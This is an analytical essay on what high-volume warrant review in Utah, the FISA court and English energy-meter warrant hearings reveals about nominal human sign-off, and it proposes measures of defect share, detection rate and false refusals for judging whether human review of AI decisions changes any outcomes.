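# What high-volume judicial warrant review teaches about nominal human oversight of AI decisions

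## How warrants are reviewed and what makes a human sign-off nominal

A search warrant is a judge's written permission for officials to search a place, seize things or intercept communications. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment allows a warrant only on "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that officers will find evidence of a crime in the place named. The officer seeking the warrant sets out those grounds in an affidavit, a statement made under oath. A magistrate, meaning any judicial officer who rules on warrant applications, then decides whether the grounds are enough. This process exists so that someone other than the investigator makes the decision. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948 that the decision belongs to "a neutral and detached magistrate" and not to an officer engaged in "ferreting out crime".

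Lawmakers and companies now want much the same arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which an AI system proposes a decision and a person has to approve it, or at least can stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the paper cited here, also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Warrant review is a good place to study that danger because American judges have ruled on a stream of similar requests for decades, they approve nearly all of them, and researchers have been able to examine the records.

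### One application, from template to signature

Utah handles its warrants through e-Warrants, an electronic system the state launched in 2008. More than forty states use something similar. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of Utah's warrant applications, gives the fullest account of how Utah's system works.

The officer logs in and picks a template. There are templates for drawing blood from a suspected drunk driver, GPS monitoring, and demanding records from an internet company, plus a general form for most other searches. The template supplies the stock language, and the officer fills in the circumstances, the facts that should amount to probable cause, the people, places and things to search, and an account of the officer's own qualifications, known as the "Hero Statement". In some districts a prosecutor commonly reads the draft before it goes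 to the judge, while in others this happens only sometimes.

An email, text message or pager alert then notifies the judge on call. Shifts last a week, two weeks or a month, depending on the district. Besides search warrants, the judge handles arrest warrants, protective orders, first appearances and bail decisions during what Utah judges informally call "Signing Week". The judge logs in and clicks on an application in the queue, which starts a timer. The timer stops when the judge either refuses the application, which requires a reason, or sends back a warrant that the software has already mostly filled in. Approving therefore takes less effort than refusing, since it requires little more than a signature.

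The judge must decide whether there is probable cause, and the standard is loose. The Supreme Court called it "a fluid concept" in 1983. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 to express it as a percentage of certainty, the average answer was about 45%, but answers ranged from 10% to 90%. A 2016 survey of 124 judges found an average near 50%, again with a wide spread. The judge must also check that the warrant is no broader than the grounds for it. For example, if an officer has good reason to think a large stolen television is in a house, the warrant cannot allow a search of small drawers.

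### One side of the story, told many times

Nobody represents the target of the search, because a warning would give the target time to move or destroy the evidence. The judge therefore sees only what the officer chose to write. Bowman (2013), in *Full Disclosure*, collects evidence on how this affects warrant affidavits. In a 1985 study, officers in three of the cities covered said they included only enough information to establish probable cause, partly to leave defence lawyers less to attack. Boilerplate was also common, and one magistrate said he checked that all of it was there "because once in a while the typist will leave something out". In a later study of San Diego drug warrants, half of the affidavits that relied on a confidential informant did so at second hand, so no officer had to swear that the informant existed.

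The same officers also come back, sometimes several times in a week, and the judge forms a view of each one. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that the judge may also consider how a refusal would affect the relationship. Some magistrates in the 1985 study admitted that an officer's reputation for truthfulness affected how closely they examined an application. It is reasonable to give a good record some weight, but doing so means the judge is partly reviewing the officer instead of the file.

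Once a judge signs a warrant, the decision mostly stands. A defendant can ask the trial court to suppress the evidence, which means keeping it out of the trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984) made that much harder. Police in Burbank, California, had obtained a warrant to search several homes after an investigation that began with a tip from an informant of unproven reliability, who described a drug sale about five months old. The trial judge and the appeals court found no probable cause. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but let the evidence in anyway, reasoning that suppression exists to deter police misconduct and that an officer who reasonably relies on a judge's signature has done nothing that needs deterring. Under this "good-faith exception", if a judge approves a warrant through an ordinary mistake, that approval is the reason the evidence stays in.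 The exception does not apply if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, if the judge "wholly abandoned" the neutral role, or if the affidavit or warrant was so plainly deficient that no officer could reasonably trust it.

A defendant can also argue that the affidavit was untrue, but must show that the officer lied or was reckless about the truth, and that the false statement was necessary to the finding of probable cause. An informant's lie does not count if the officer reasonably believed it, which is why Bowman calls such challenges almost impossible to win when the warrant rests on a tip.

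In a 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, defendants moved to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. The good-faith exception can only have made success harder since. Part of the reason for these low figures, according to Bar-Gill and Friedman's *Taking Warrants Seriously* (2012), is that the judges who hear these motions see only cases in which the search found something, and they are reluctant to exclude evidence against someone who is plainly guilty. Magistrates learn little about these outcomes. None of the judges de Figueiredo and colleagues spoke to described any routine for learning whether a search they had approved found what the officer expected.

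### An AI system in the officer's place

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to propose which claims to refuse, and an employee has to confirm each refusal. The employee's position is similar to the judge's, with some important differences.

| | Officer seeking warrants | AI system awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who addresses the reviewer | Only the officer | Only the system; the customer is absent |
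| Form of the request | Templates and stock phrases | The same layout and tone every time |
| Quality | Probably mostly sound | Mostly sound, or the insurer would not use it |
| Volume | Heavy, on top of other duties | Heavy, often all day |
| Correction after approval | Rare | Rare unless the customer appeals |
| Stake in being right | An oath and a career | None |
| Cost of one more request | Some of the officer's time | Almost nothing |
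| Pattern of errors | Differs between officers | One error can recur across many items |
| Record | Utah's courts keep no refused affidavits | The insurer can log everything |

The comparison does not hold in the bottom four rows. An officer whose evidence courts repeatedly suppress may face a transfer or demotion, so officers have a personal reason not to file applications that will fail. An AI system has no job to lose, and a refusal usually improves its later requests only if somebody uses the refusal to retrain the system or rewrite its instructions.

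The effort of applying for a warrant also matters. Pearl (2025), in *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights*, argues that the old procedure discouraged weak requests because it was a nuisance: the officer had to write out an application, travel to the courthouse and answer the magistrate's questions. With an electronic form, she thinks, officers may as well "roll the dice". She argues from incentives and does not count weak applications before and after the change, so for police this remains a plausible conjecture. A machine can produce another request with almost no effort, which leaves the reviewer's attention as the only scarce resource in the process.

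An officer's misunderstanding of a rule affects only that officer's affidavits, but a model that misapplies one clause of an insurance policy may do so in every claim that involves the clause. An employee who misses the mistake in one claim will probably miss it in others, but catching it once can be enough to fix it in all of them.

Human review of AI decisions can leave a fuller record than warrant review does. Utah's Department of Public Safety told de Figueiredo and colleagues that it purges electronic warrants 21 days after submission, and the courts' administrative office said that it did not keep refused or withdrawn affidavits. The researchers could read the warrants that judges had signed but not the ones they had refused. An insurer whose staff review AI decisions can store every proposal the AI makes, every click by the reviewer and the time between them.

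### What would change without the reviewer

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a mandatory approval a gate, because no decision can be made without it, and call a person a switch if they can step in but the process does not need their consent. They argue that a gate may be no safeguard at all, although it sounds stronger than a switch. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, is not overseeing those decisions.

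A better test is to ask what would change if every request were approved automatically, with no reviewer. Defective items that the reviewer would have refused would take effect. Requesters might also become less careful, knowing that nobody would look. Bar-Gill and Friedman defend warrants partly because officers adjust their requests to what magistrates demand. Oversight is nominal when human sign-off changes almost no outcomes, either by catching defective items or by making requesters more careful. This test fits the definition used by Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

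Three quantities make this measurable. The defect share, q, is the share of submitted items that the reviewer should refuse. The detection rate, d, is the share of defective items that the reviewer refuses. The false-refusal rate, f, is the share of sound items that the reviewer refuses.

Take 1,000 applications with q = 5%, d = 60% and f = 2%. Fifty are defective, of which the reviewer refuses 30 and signs 20. Of the 950 sound applications the reviewer wrongly refuses 19. With an automatic yes in the reviewer's place, 50 defective items take effect instead of 20, provided that the requesters carry on as before. If they grow careless and the defect share rises to 8%, then 80 take effect, and the review was preventing 60 bad outcomes and not 30. Writing q₀ for the defect share without a reviewer, the defects prevented per item submitted are

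q₀ − q(1 − d) = (q₀ − q) + qd

The term (q₀ − q) is the gain from more careful requests and qd is the gain from refusals. Oversight is nominal when both are close to zero. The formula assumes a constant number of requests, which is doubtful where making a request takes no effort.

These quantities are hard to measure. Judges' thresholds for probable cause range from 10% to 90%, so they will disagree about which applications are defective, and q depends on whose standard one applies. And qd can be small even when review is careful, if almost no defective applications arrive. Baum and Laux point out that a watchful overseer who never intervenes still serves a purpose, because that person would have stopped a defective output had one appeared. The test therefore has to cover defective items that might arrive as well as those that did.

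A case from Arizona in autumn 2026 shows the good and the harm that one refusal can do. It concerned an arrest rather than a search, but the question was again probable cause. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes a statement in which a trooper reported stopping a man who had driven at over 100 mph and smelled of alcohol. The statement ended with a note that an AI tool, Truleo, had helped to generate it. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether a machine had authored the factual allegations, and he released the suspect, who then missed his trial date. The allegations were strong, so this refusal may belong under f as easily as under d. Later that month, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that the county's prosecutors had emailed a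 warning to police agencies. If the refusal prompted the email, the refusal's main effect was on reports that officers had not yet written, which a count of refusals would not include.

Real review depends on four conditions: time, information, authority to refuse, and independence from the requester. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes a similar list from Sterz and colleagues: causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, and epistemic access is close to information. Self-control includes staying attentive, which time allows but does not guarantee. Although independence is cruder than fitting intentions, it is easier to audit, because records can show who picked the reviewer but not what the reviewer wanted.

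Judges meet these conditions unevenly. They have full authority to refuse, probably more than the insurer's employee, who may have to justify each override to a manager. Their time is short; the median review in Utah took three minutes. The affidavit is usually all the judge has, so more time would not reveal what the officer left out. Independence is the hardest condition to assess. Judges do not work for the police, but Bowman reports that some magistrates in the 1985 study saw their role as assisting law enforcement. A 1979 report on Virginia's courts also recorded the view that the police know the facts best and that the magistrate "should generally issue the warrant".

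## What time records show: 33,465 warrant reviews in Utah

Time is the easiest condition of real review to measure if someone records when the reviewer opens the file, but courts seldom do. A court may know when an officer submitted an application and when the judge ruled on it, but the application can sit unread for an hour in between, so those two times are a poor measure of how long the review took. Utah's e-Warrants software also records, to the second, when the judge first opens the application. De Figueiredo and colleagues know of no other state that keeps this timestamp, and their study relies on it.

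### Where the records come from

The study joins two sets of records. The first came from Utah's Department of Public Safety, which holds four timestamps for each application: when the officer submitted it, when the judge first opened it, when the judge decided, and when the officer served the warrant. The department at first refused to release the records but did so after an administrative appeal, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues' appendix. It began recording the first opening only on 28 March 2017, and the data end on 29 January 2020. In that time, 119 judges carried out 33,465 reviews for more than 3,200 officers, counting resubmitted applications separately.

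The second set is the text of the affidavits, from the courts' case database. The database's rules forbid automated downloading, so the researchers saved the files one by one and used software to extract the text and count the words. The courts don't keep refused or withdrawn affidavits, so the study has review times for those applications but no word counts, and it can't show whether they were longer or more complicated. The researchers also had to use the duty rota to infer which judge had refused an application, and they could reconstruct the rota in six of Utah's eight districts.

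The resulting review time is an upper limit on reading time because it also includes interruptions, edits to the warrant and the clicks needed to send it back. Short times are therefore more informative than long ones, since a judge with a 40-second record read for at most 40 seconds, while a 40-minute record may include a lunch break.

That rule would not hold if the clock were faulty. Some judges told the researchers that the software had logged them out mid-review, and if logging back in restarted the clock, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers looked for restarts and found none, but they concede that the data in the form they received would probably not reveal them.

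### Three minutes

The times, in minutes and seconds, were as follows. The last column leaves out 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours.

| Decision | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 | 6:47 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 | 38:04 |
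| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 | 9:03 |

Judges finished 3,684 reviews, or 11%, in a minute or less.

This pace may not be unique to Utah. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. According to press reports cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the judge who approved the search signed five "no-knock" warrants, which let police enter without announcing themselves, within twelve minutes. That averages 2 minutes 24 seconds per warrant, slightly less than Utah's median for an approval.

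Refusals in Utah took more than twice as long as approvals, the reverse of what we would expect if judges worked through a checklist. If a warrant has to meet three requirements, a judge can refuse it as soon as one is missing but must find all three before approving it. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Part of the difference is probably because judges have to give a reason only when they refuse, and refused applications may also have been longer. Still, writing a sentence of explanation should not take four minutes, and the researchers' conclusion seems at least partly right. If so, most of the time spent on an approval goes to a first skim, and the value of the review depends on whether that skim catches the applications that need a second look.

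### Could the judges have read the affidavits?

The median approved affidavit has 979 words, about four double-spaced pages. Adults silently read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis of 190 studies. At that speed, 979 words take about 4 minutes and 7 seconds. The median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds. To read all 979 words in that time, a judge would have to read about 346 words a minute. Judges probably read legal documents faster than other people do, but this would be fast even for them.

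However, much of an affidavit hardly needs reading. About 188 words are template text, and the "Hero Statement" about the officer's experience matters less than the facts of the case. The researchers trained a language model on hand-marked examples to pick out those facts, which had a median length of 465 words. Reading that many words at ordinary speed takes 1 minute and 57 seconds, which leaves nearly a minute to check the scope of the warrant and sign it. The model tended to miss some of the relevant text, so the true figure is somewhat higher. Still, the median review time alone does not prove that judges left facts unread.

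De Figueiredo and colleagues write that judges skimmed, or did not finish, at least half of the affidavits they approved. That is a fair description of the full texts, but it does not distinguish judges who skipped only the template, and so missed nothing, from judges who skipped the facts and so did not review the application.

Medians also don't show how time and length combine in a single review. The researchers plotted each approved affidavit's length against its review time and drew lines for reading speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. Any review below a line was too short for the judge to have read the whole affidavit at that speed. Many reviews fall below even the fastest line, and some still do when the word count includes only the facts. In a podcast interview, Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), co-author Brett Hashimoto, a linguist,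 put skimming at around 450 words a minute and the practical upper limit at about 500. The article calls the share of reviews below the lines "substantial" but doesn't give a figure, which would be more useful than the median.

The clearest evidence comes from what the researchers call "minute warrants", which judges approved in 60 seconds or less. There were 1,863 of these after the researchers removed drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median affidavit was 1,008 words long, slightly longer than for approvals in general, and the facts alone ran to 438 words. The median review took 43 seconds, and a tenth took nine seconds or less. A person reading at ordinary speed covers about 170 words in 43 seconds, less than two-fifths of those facts. To finish them in that time, a judge would have to read about 610 words a minute and do nothing else.

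Some of these affidavits must have been easy to review. Of the 40 the researchers read, several were very short or consisted mostly of the officer's credentials. But one contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument for a night-time, no-knock search, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds, too little time to read it at any plausible speed.

Nobody has established how long a proper review should take. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in December 2025, noted that the researchers acknowledge this, but he still found their concerns persuasive. Judges' reactions to the results offer a rough standard. They were divided on whether three minutes was enough for a typical application, but nearly all were troubled by reviews of under a minute, according to Proof Over Precedent. An auditor who wants to know whether people are reading should therefore look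 first at the fastest reviews and at how much text each one involved.

### Do longer affidavits get more time?

If judges read what they approve, longer affidavits should take longer to review. De Figueiredo and colleagues at first found a relationship they call "effectively zero". The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they counted only the words that state facts, it was 0.066.

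The paper's own regression gives a different impression. It estimates the effect of length on review time, holding constant the district, date, type of warrant and characteristics of the judge. In the preferred version, each extra word adds about a tenth of a second, so 600 more words add a minute, and the result is statistically significant.

The two findings are compatible, because they measure different things. A regression slope is the average extra time per word. A correlation also depends on how much review times vary for every other reason. In a simple regression the two are linked by

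slope = correlation × (spread of times ÷ spread of lengths)

where "spread" means the standard deviation. With a slope of 0.1 seconds a word and a correlation of 0.069, the spread of times has to be about 1.45 seconds for each word of spread in length. Suppose, for illustration, that lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 words. Times would then need one of about 24 minutes. That is quite possible in data where the median approval takes under three minutes and the longest one that the authors kept took 43 hours. A judge who opens a file and goes to dinner adds a great deal of variation that has nothing to do with length, and this can bury a real relationship. A correlation based on rank order would suffer much less from the problem.

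Grouping the warrants by type of crime removes some of this noise. The table uses the study's medians for approved warrants that involve a single type of crime. The last column divides one median by the other, so it is a rough index rather than any judge's actual reading speed.

| Type of crime | Median words | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle (mostly drink-driving) | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
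| Drugs (only 31 warrants) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The paper stresses how little the times differ among the longer types, but across the whole table, types with more to read generally got more time, at a fairly steady rate. Judges seem to respond to length, though the regression suggests the response is weak, since an extra minute per 600 words is faster than Hashimoto's limit for skimming. This fits equally poorly with the idea that judges sign everything unseen and the idea that they read everything.

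### The explanations the authors tested

Judges, lawyers and academics who saw early results suggested innocent reasons for the short times, and the researchers tested four of them.

Drink-driving cases explain only a small part of the short review times. Officers need a warrant to draw a suspected drunk driver's blood, and these warrants are likely to be reviewed quickly because alcohol leaves the body within hours and the affidavits are nearly identical. The median for the 6,256 approvals of this kind was 1:58. Excluding them raises the overall median by only 21 seconds, from 2:50 to 3:11.

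The second suggestion, that judges sensibly skip the boilerplate, is the strongest of the four. It doesn't change the recorded times, but it cuts the necessary reading by about half, so the median review time alone proves little. It still doesn't explain the warrants reviewed in a minute.

The third possible explanation was near-duplicates. When police investigate a group of suspects, they may file several affidavits that differ only in a name or an address, and a judge can reasonably read the first with care and glance at the others. The researchers compared every approved affidavit with every other, about 900 million comparisons, using a measure of how many words two texts share, and dropped every affidavit that had a close match. If near-duplicates explained the speed, the median should have risen, but it fell by 12 seconds, to 2:38. The test is imprecise because it removes the first affidavit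 in each batch, which the judge presumably read properly, along with the copies. Dropping only the later copies that went to the same judge would have been a better test. However, the proportion of minute warrants with a close match was about the same as among approvals generally, and it should have been much higher if copies explained the speed.

Finally, resubmissions do not explain the short review times. A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the part that the officer has corrected, but excluding resubmissions raises the median for approvals from 2:50 to just 2:53.

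A fifth possibility, which the paper could not test, is that a judge might read until the facts are sufficient and then stop. The paper argues that this is unlikely because time and length are only weakly related across crimes of differing complexity. But stopping early would itself weaken that relationship, since the time would depend on where the decisive facts appear rather than on the document's length. The paper's better argument is that facts near the end of an affidavit can undermine facts near the beginning, and that each item on the list to be searched needs its own support. A judge who stops early may be right that a search is justified and still approve one that is too broad.

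### Fast judges and slow judges

Judges in the same district should receive broadly similar applications over time, so comparing them avoids some of the uncertainty about how long a review ought to take. About half the judges had a median approval time of three minutes or less, twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of around one minute. In the Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

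Some of these judges must be giving similar files too little scrutiny or more than they need, but it is harder to tell which ones. In the regression, each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval, which could reflect skill or fatigue with the task. Former criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges, although they should know better than most what makes a warrant fail. The article reports no significant difference for former prosecutors in one place and two extra minutes in another, so that result is best set aside. Assignment was also not random, and officers sometimes held an application back until a different judge came on duty. A reviewer's speed is a reason to look at that person's files, but on its own it is weak evidence of carelessness.

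Longer reviews would add substantially to a judge's workload. The Third District received 15,953 submissions over 1,038 days, or about 15 a day, and a district usually has one judge on call. Reviewing them takes about 47 minutes a day at the median pace, but would take more than two and a half hours at ten minutes each, on top of the judge's other on-call duties. Statewide submissions also grew from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. De Figueiredo and colleagues advise against requiring judges to spend a minimum time on each application, since a timer would keep officers waiting and might not make judges read more. An employer who set a minimum viewing time for staff approving AI decisions would have the same problems, and would also lose the information that short times provide.

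### The judiciary's reply

Utah's judiciary rejected the study's conclusions in a statement that appeared in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said that it had raised concerns about the method and identified inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the authors chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It added that, according to its own data, judges spend "an average of approximately 12 minutes reviewing each warrant".

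The statement does not specify the inaccuracies, so outsiders cannot assess them. The 12-minute figure does not contradict the study. The three-minute figure is a median, although KSL NewsRadio mistakenly called it an average, and a few very large values can pull an average far above the median. One refusal has a recorded review time of 181,774 minutes, or about 126 days, presumably because the judge opened the application and forgot about it. That record alone adds almost five and a half minutes to the average for all 33,465 reviews.

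The average is 22 minutes 45 seconds with every record included, and 9 minutes 3 seconds without the 17 longest. Restoring one of those 17, an approval that took 59 days, would raise it to about 11 minutes 35 seconds, very close to the judiciary's figure of 12 minutes. The judiciary may have calculated its average in some other way, but it could have used nearly the same records that yield a median of three minutes. The median is the better guide to what happens to a typical application, since a file left open for two months has not been under review all that time. Publishing the judiciary's own median, and the time for its fastest tenth of reviews, would do much to settle the dispute.

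The possible clock fault could explain a median of three minutes only if restarts affected a large share of all reviews, which is hard to believe of a fault that left no trace. It could more easily explain the very shortest times. Fewer than 200 of the minute warrants took nine seconds or less, so a modest number of faults could have produced many of them.

### An observer with a watch

*The Search Warrant Process* (Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter, 1984) summarises an older project, which led to the 1985 study that Bowman draws on. A team member lived for three and a half months in an American city that the team calls "River City". Project staff watched officers present 84 applications to magistrates in person, so the software question does not arise. The median review took 2 minutes 12 seconds and the mean was 2 minutes 48 seconds.

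Eighty-four hearings in one city are a small sample, and they are not strictly comparable with Utah, where the recorded time also includes the preparation of the warrant, but the results are still strikingly similar. Quick review clearly existed well before electronic warrants, and a faulty timer cannot explain the short hearings in this sample. If the observer's presence had any effect, it probably slowed the magistrates down. The magistrates could also question the officer face to face, which a judge reading a screen usually does not do, but they often asked for information already in the affidavit. Van Duizend and colleagues took this as a further sign of cursory reading.

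Magistrates across the project's seven cities estimated that reviews took three to ten minutes on average, but the observed average was under three. Judges in Utah were similarly surprised by the minute warrants, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend. An organisation that asks its reviewers how long they take will probably get an overestimate.

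### What a short review means in court

In *State v. Roberts* (2018), Utah's Court of Appeals gave little encouragement to defendants who hope to attack a warrant because the judge reviewed it quickly. Police had traced a stolen phone to the defendant's house and were searching for it under a warrant when an officer found prescription drugs in bottles that did not bear the defendant's name. The officer applied for a second warrant to search for drugs, and the judge granted it less than five minutes after the officer submitted it. The defendant argued that the court should therefore treat the decision with scepticism.

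*UT*, a lawyer's blog post about the case, reprints the footnote in which the court answered him. The affidavit was two pages long, with three paragraphs of facts, some of which the judge already knew from the first warrant. The court held that five minutes was enough for a diligent magistrate and commended "the magistrate in this case for his promptness". The ruling is reasonable on these facts, because if two pages hold about 500 words, they take around two minutes to read. The court was right to compare the time with the length and novelty of the material, but it did not decide whether 46 seconds would be enough for 2,700 words.

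Even proof that a judge didn't read a warrant might not help the defendant. The lawyer who wrote the post recalls a judge who used to chat with lawyers in his chambers while he swore in officers and signed their warrants without reading them. The lawyer never challenged a warrant on that ground because, whenever he checked, the affidavit showed probable cause, and he concluded that a court would uphold the warrant anyway. De Figueiredo and colleagues still encourage defence lawyers to raise short review times, in the hope that courts will defer less to the original approval, but they accept that the defendant must still show that probable cause was missing.

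## What approval rates can and cannot show

Few courts record how long judges spend on a warrant, but many count how often judges approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of evidence should be considered together. A three-minute review may just be efficient if the judge regularly picks out bad applications, but it provides little check if the judge never refuses any. Approval rates are easy to calculate but easy to misread, partly because the same applications can produce several rates.

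### One set of applications, several rates

In the headline figures, Utah judges approved 93.14% of applications on first submission and 98.14% eventually. Other ways of counting the same records give rates as low as 90%.

| What the rate covers | Approved |
|---|---|
| First submissions, counting withdrawals as failures | 89.90% |
| First submissions, leaving out withdrawals | 93.56% |
| Every decision, including those on resubmissions | 93.14% |
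| Final outcomes, counting withdrawals as failures | 96.96% |
| Final outcomes, leaving out withdrawals | 98.14% |

The article presents 93.14% as the approval rate for first submissions, but that figure is exactly the share of approvals among all 32,012 decisions in the data. The article also mentions 93.56%, which is the rate its breakdown of first submissions (89.90% approved, 6.19% refused, 3.91% withdrawn) gives when withdrawals are excluded. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

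The gap between first and final outcomes matters more. About 10% of applications failed at the first attempt, and officers later won approval for seven in ten of those. They submitted one application 17 times. A refusal was useful if the officer then corrected a real fault, but not if the officer sent in much the same text and got a different answer. The final count includes only the approval in either case, and nobody can compare the two versions because the courts do not keep refused affidavits.

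Withdrawals are also ambiguous. De Figueiredo and colleagues leave them out of their headline rates because no judge ruled on them, though they think it reasonable to assume that judges would have refused most of them. An officer might withdraw an application because the judge objected to it, in which case the review worked without producing a refusal.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance, is a more extreme example. In its annual letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the government filed 254 final applications in 2025, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250, including eight whose orders it modified, for an approval rate of 100%.

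But the government normally has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. If the court raises questions, the government can change the proposal, or withdraw it after learning that the court would not grant it. The courts' administrative office counts these proposals instead. Of 257 proposals in the same year, the court granted 157 as they stood, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so 39% did not go through as the government first wrote them.

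The Justice Department, which has an interest in the court appearing rigorous, calls this a "robust interaction". The figures do not distinguish a corrected date from a major restriction on who the government may monitor. Still, some of the court's objections are substantial. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a January 2025 opinion in which the court refused to allow a surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet legal requirements.

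Ordinary criminal wiretaps have no comparable second count. Judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps in 2014 and denied one application (infoDOCKET, 2015). In 2015 they authorised 4,148 and denied none (The Washington Times, 2016). The latest edition, U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, records 1,735 authorisations and 1,242 extensions "requested and authorized", and its written analysis does not mention denials. These numbers could result from judges approving anything they are sent or from prosecutors resolving every problem before they file.

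### How very different reviewers reach 98%

Even a carefully defined approval rate mixes together the quality of the applications and the quality of the review. In terms of the defect share q, the detection rate d and the false-refusal rate f, correct refusals make up qd of all submissions and wrong refusals make up (1 − q)f. The reviewer approves the rest:

approval rate = 1 − qd − (1 − q)f

This is one equation with three unknowns, so many combinations of values give the same approval rate. The table shows three reviewers who each handle 1,000 applications and approve 980.

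| Reviewer | q | d | f | Defective items refused | Sound items refused | Defective items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless, with good applications | 2% | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, with poor applications | 20% | 10% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Always wrong when refusing | 2% | 0 | 2.04% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The faultless reviewer approves no defective applications, while the weak reviewer approves 180, so nearly one in five of the weak reviewer's approved warrants should have been refused. An observer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell these two reviewers apart, or rule out the reviewer who refuses only valid applications.

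An approval rate can, however, set a limit on how much good the refusals do. Correct refusals cannot outnumber all refusals, so qd can never exceed 1 minus the approval rate. A reviewer who approves 98% of items stops at most 20 defective ones in every thousand. If someone also has an independent estimate of the defect share, the limit applies to the detection rate:

d ≤ refusal rate ÷ q

For example, if an audit finds that 10% of submissions were defective and the reviewer refused 2%, the reviewer caught at most a fifth of the defects. That limit will be too low unless the refusal rate includes everything the reviewer's objections stopped or changed. If we count only final applications, the surveillance court's review would seem to have prevented almost nothing in 2025, but if we count proposals, it may have improved up to 39% of them.

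### Half a million warrants and 75 refusals

A scandal over energy meters in England and Wales provides the independent estimate that is usually missing. When a customer falls into debt, an energy company can ask magistrates for a warrant to enter the home and fit a prepayment meter, which supplies gas or electricity only while it has credit. The meter can stop the debt from growing, but it is dangerous for someone who relies on a ventilator or cannot get to a shop to top up.

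Robin Cantrill-Fenwick, a magistrate who resigned in 2022 over these warrants, described the review to MPs in the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2023). When he started, the company's representative came to court, took an oath and presented a few applications at a time. The magistrates had each application in front of them and worked through a checklist that included the amount owed and whether anyone vulnerable lived there. They could ask how often the company had tried to contact the customer, and they sometimes refused the warrant.

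In 2019 the courts moved to bulk hearings by telephone. The representative read out a standard declaration while the magistrates looked at a spreadsheet, which in Cantrill-Fenwick's experience listed 50 to 100 addresses. He said he could not have picked one out and asked about it, and that magistrates depended entirely on the representative to withdraw weak cases. The BBC's *Courts waved through warrants to forcefit prepayment meters* reported lists of 100 to 1,000 cases and hearings that took "a maximum of 15 minutes", which allows at most nine seconds per case for 100 cases and less than one second for 1,000.

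The law itself did not change. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice* gives the number of energy warrants that magistrates granted and refused each year. The last column is calculated from those counts.

| Year | Granted | Refused | Refusals per 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 277,142 | 1,824 | 654 |
| 2020 | 221,494 | 43 | 19 |
| 2021 | 332,277 | 36 | 11 |
| 2022 | 367,084 | 56 | 15 |

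When nearly everything passes, the number of refusals is much more informative than the approval rate. Between July 2021 and December 2022, magistrates refused 75 of 536,214 applications. The approval rate rose from 99.3% in 2019 to 99.98% in 2022, a change that would be barely visible on a chart. At the 2019 rate, magistrates would have refused about 2,400 applications in 2022, but they refused 56.

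These are management figures, which the ministry checks less thoroughly than official statistics, and they cover every kind of energy warrant. Applications may have improved, or representatives may have withdrawn more of the bad ones. But the refusal rate fell by about 97% just after the procedure changed, and better applications seem unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. Internal guidance from early 2023, which Cantrill-Fenwick read to the MPs, told magistrates that once an applicant had sworn to the legal requirements, a refusal would normally be "irrational".

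In February 2023, after *The Times* reported that debt agents had broken into vulnerable people's homes, Lord Justice Edis suspended applications for prepayment-meter warrants. In his guidance, quoted by Local Government Lawyer, he said that magistrates had "reasonably placed reliance" on the companies' sworn assurances. The Magistrates' Association (2023) also said that its members had followed the correct procedures. Both statements may be true, because a reviewer can faithfully follow a procedure that cannot reveal defects.

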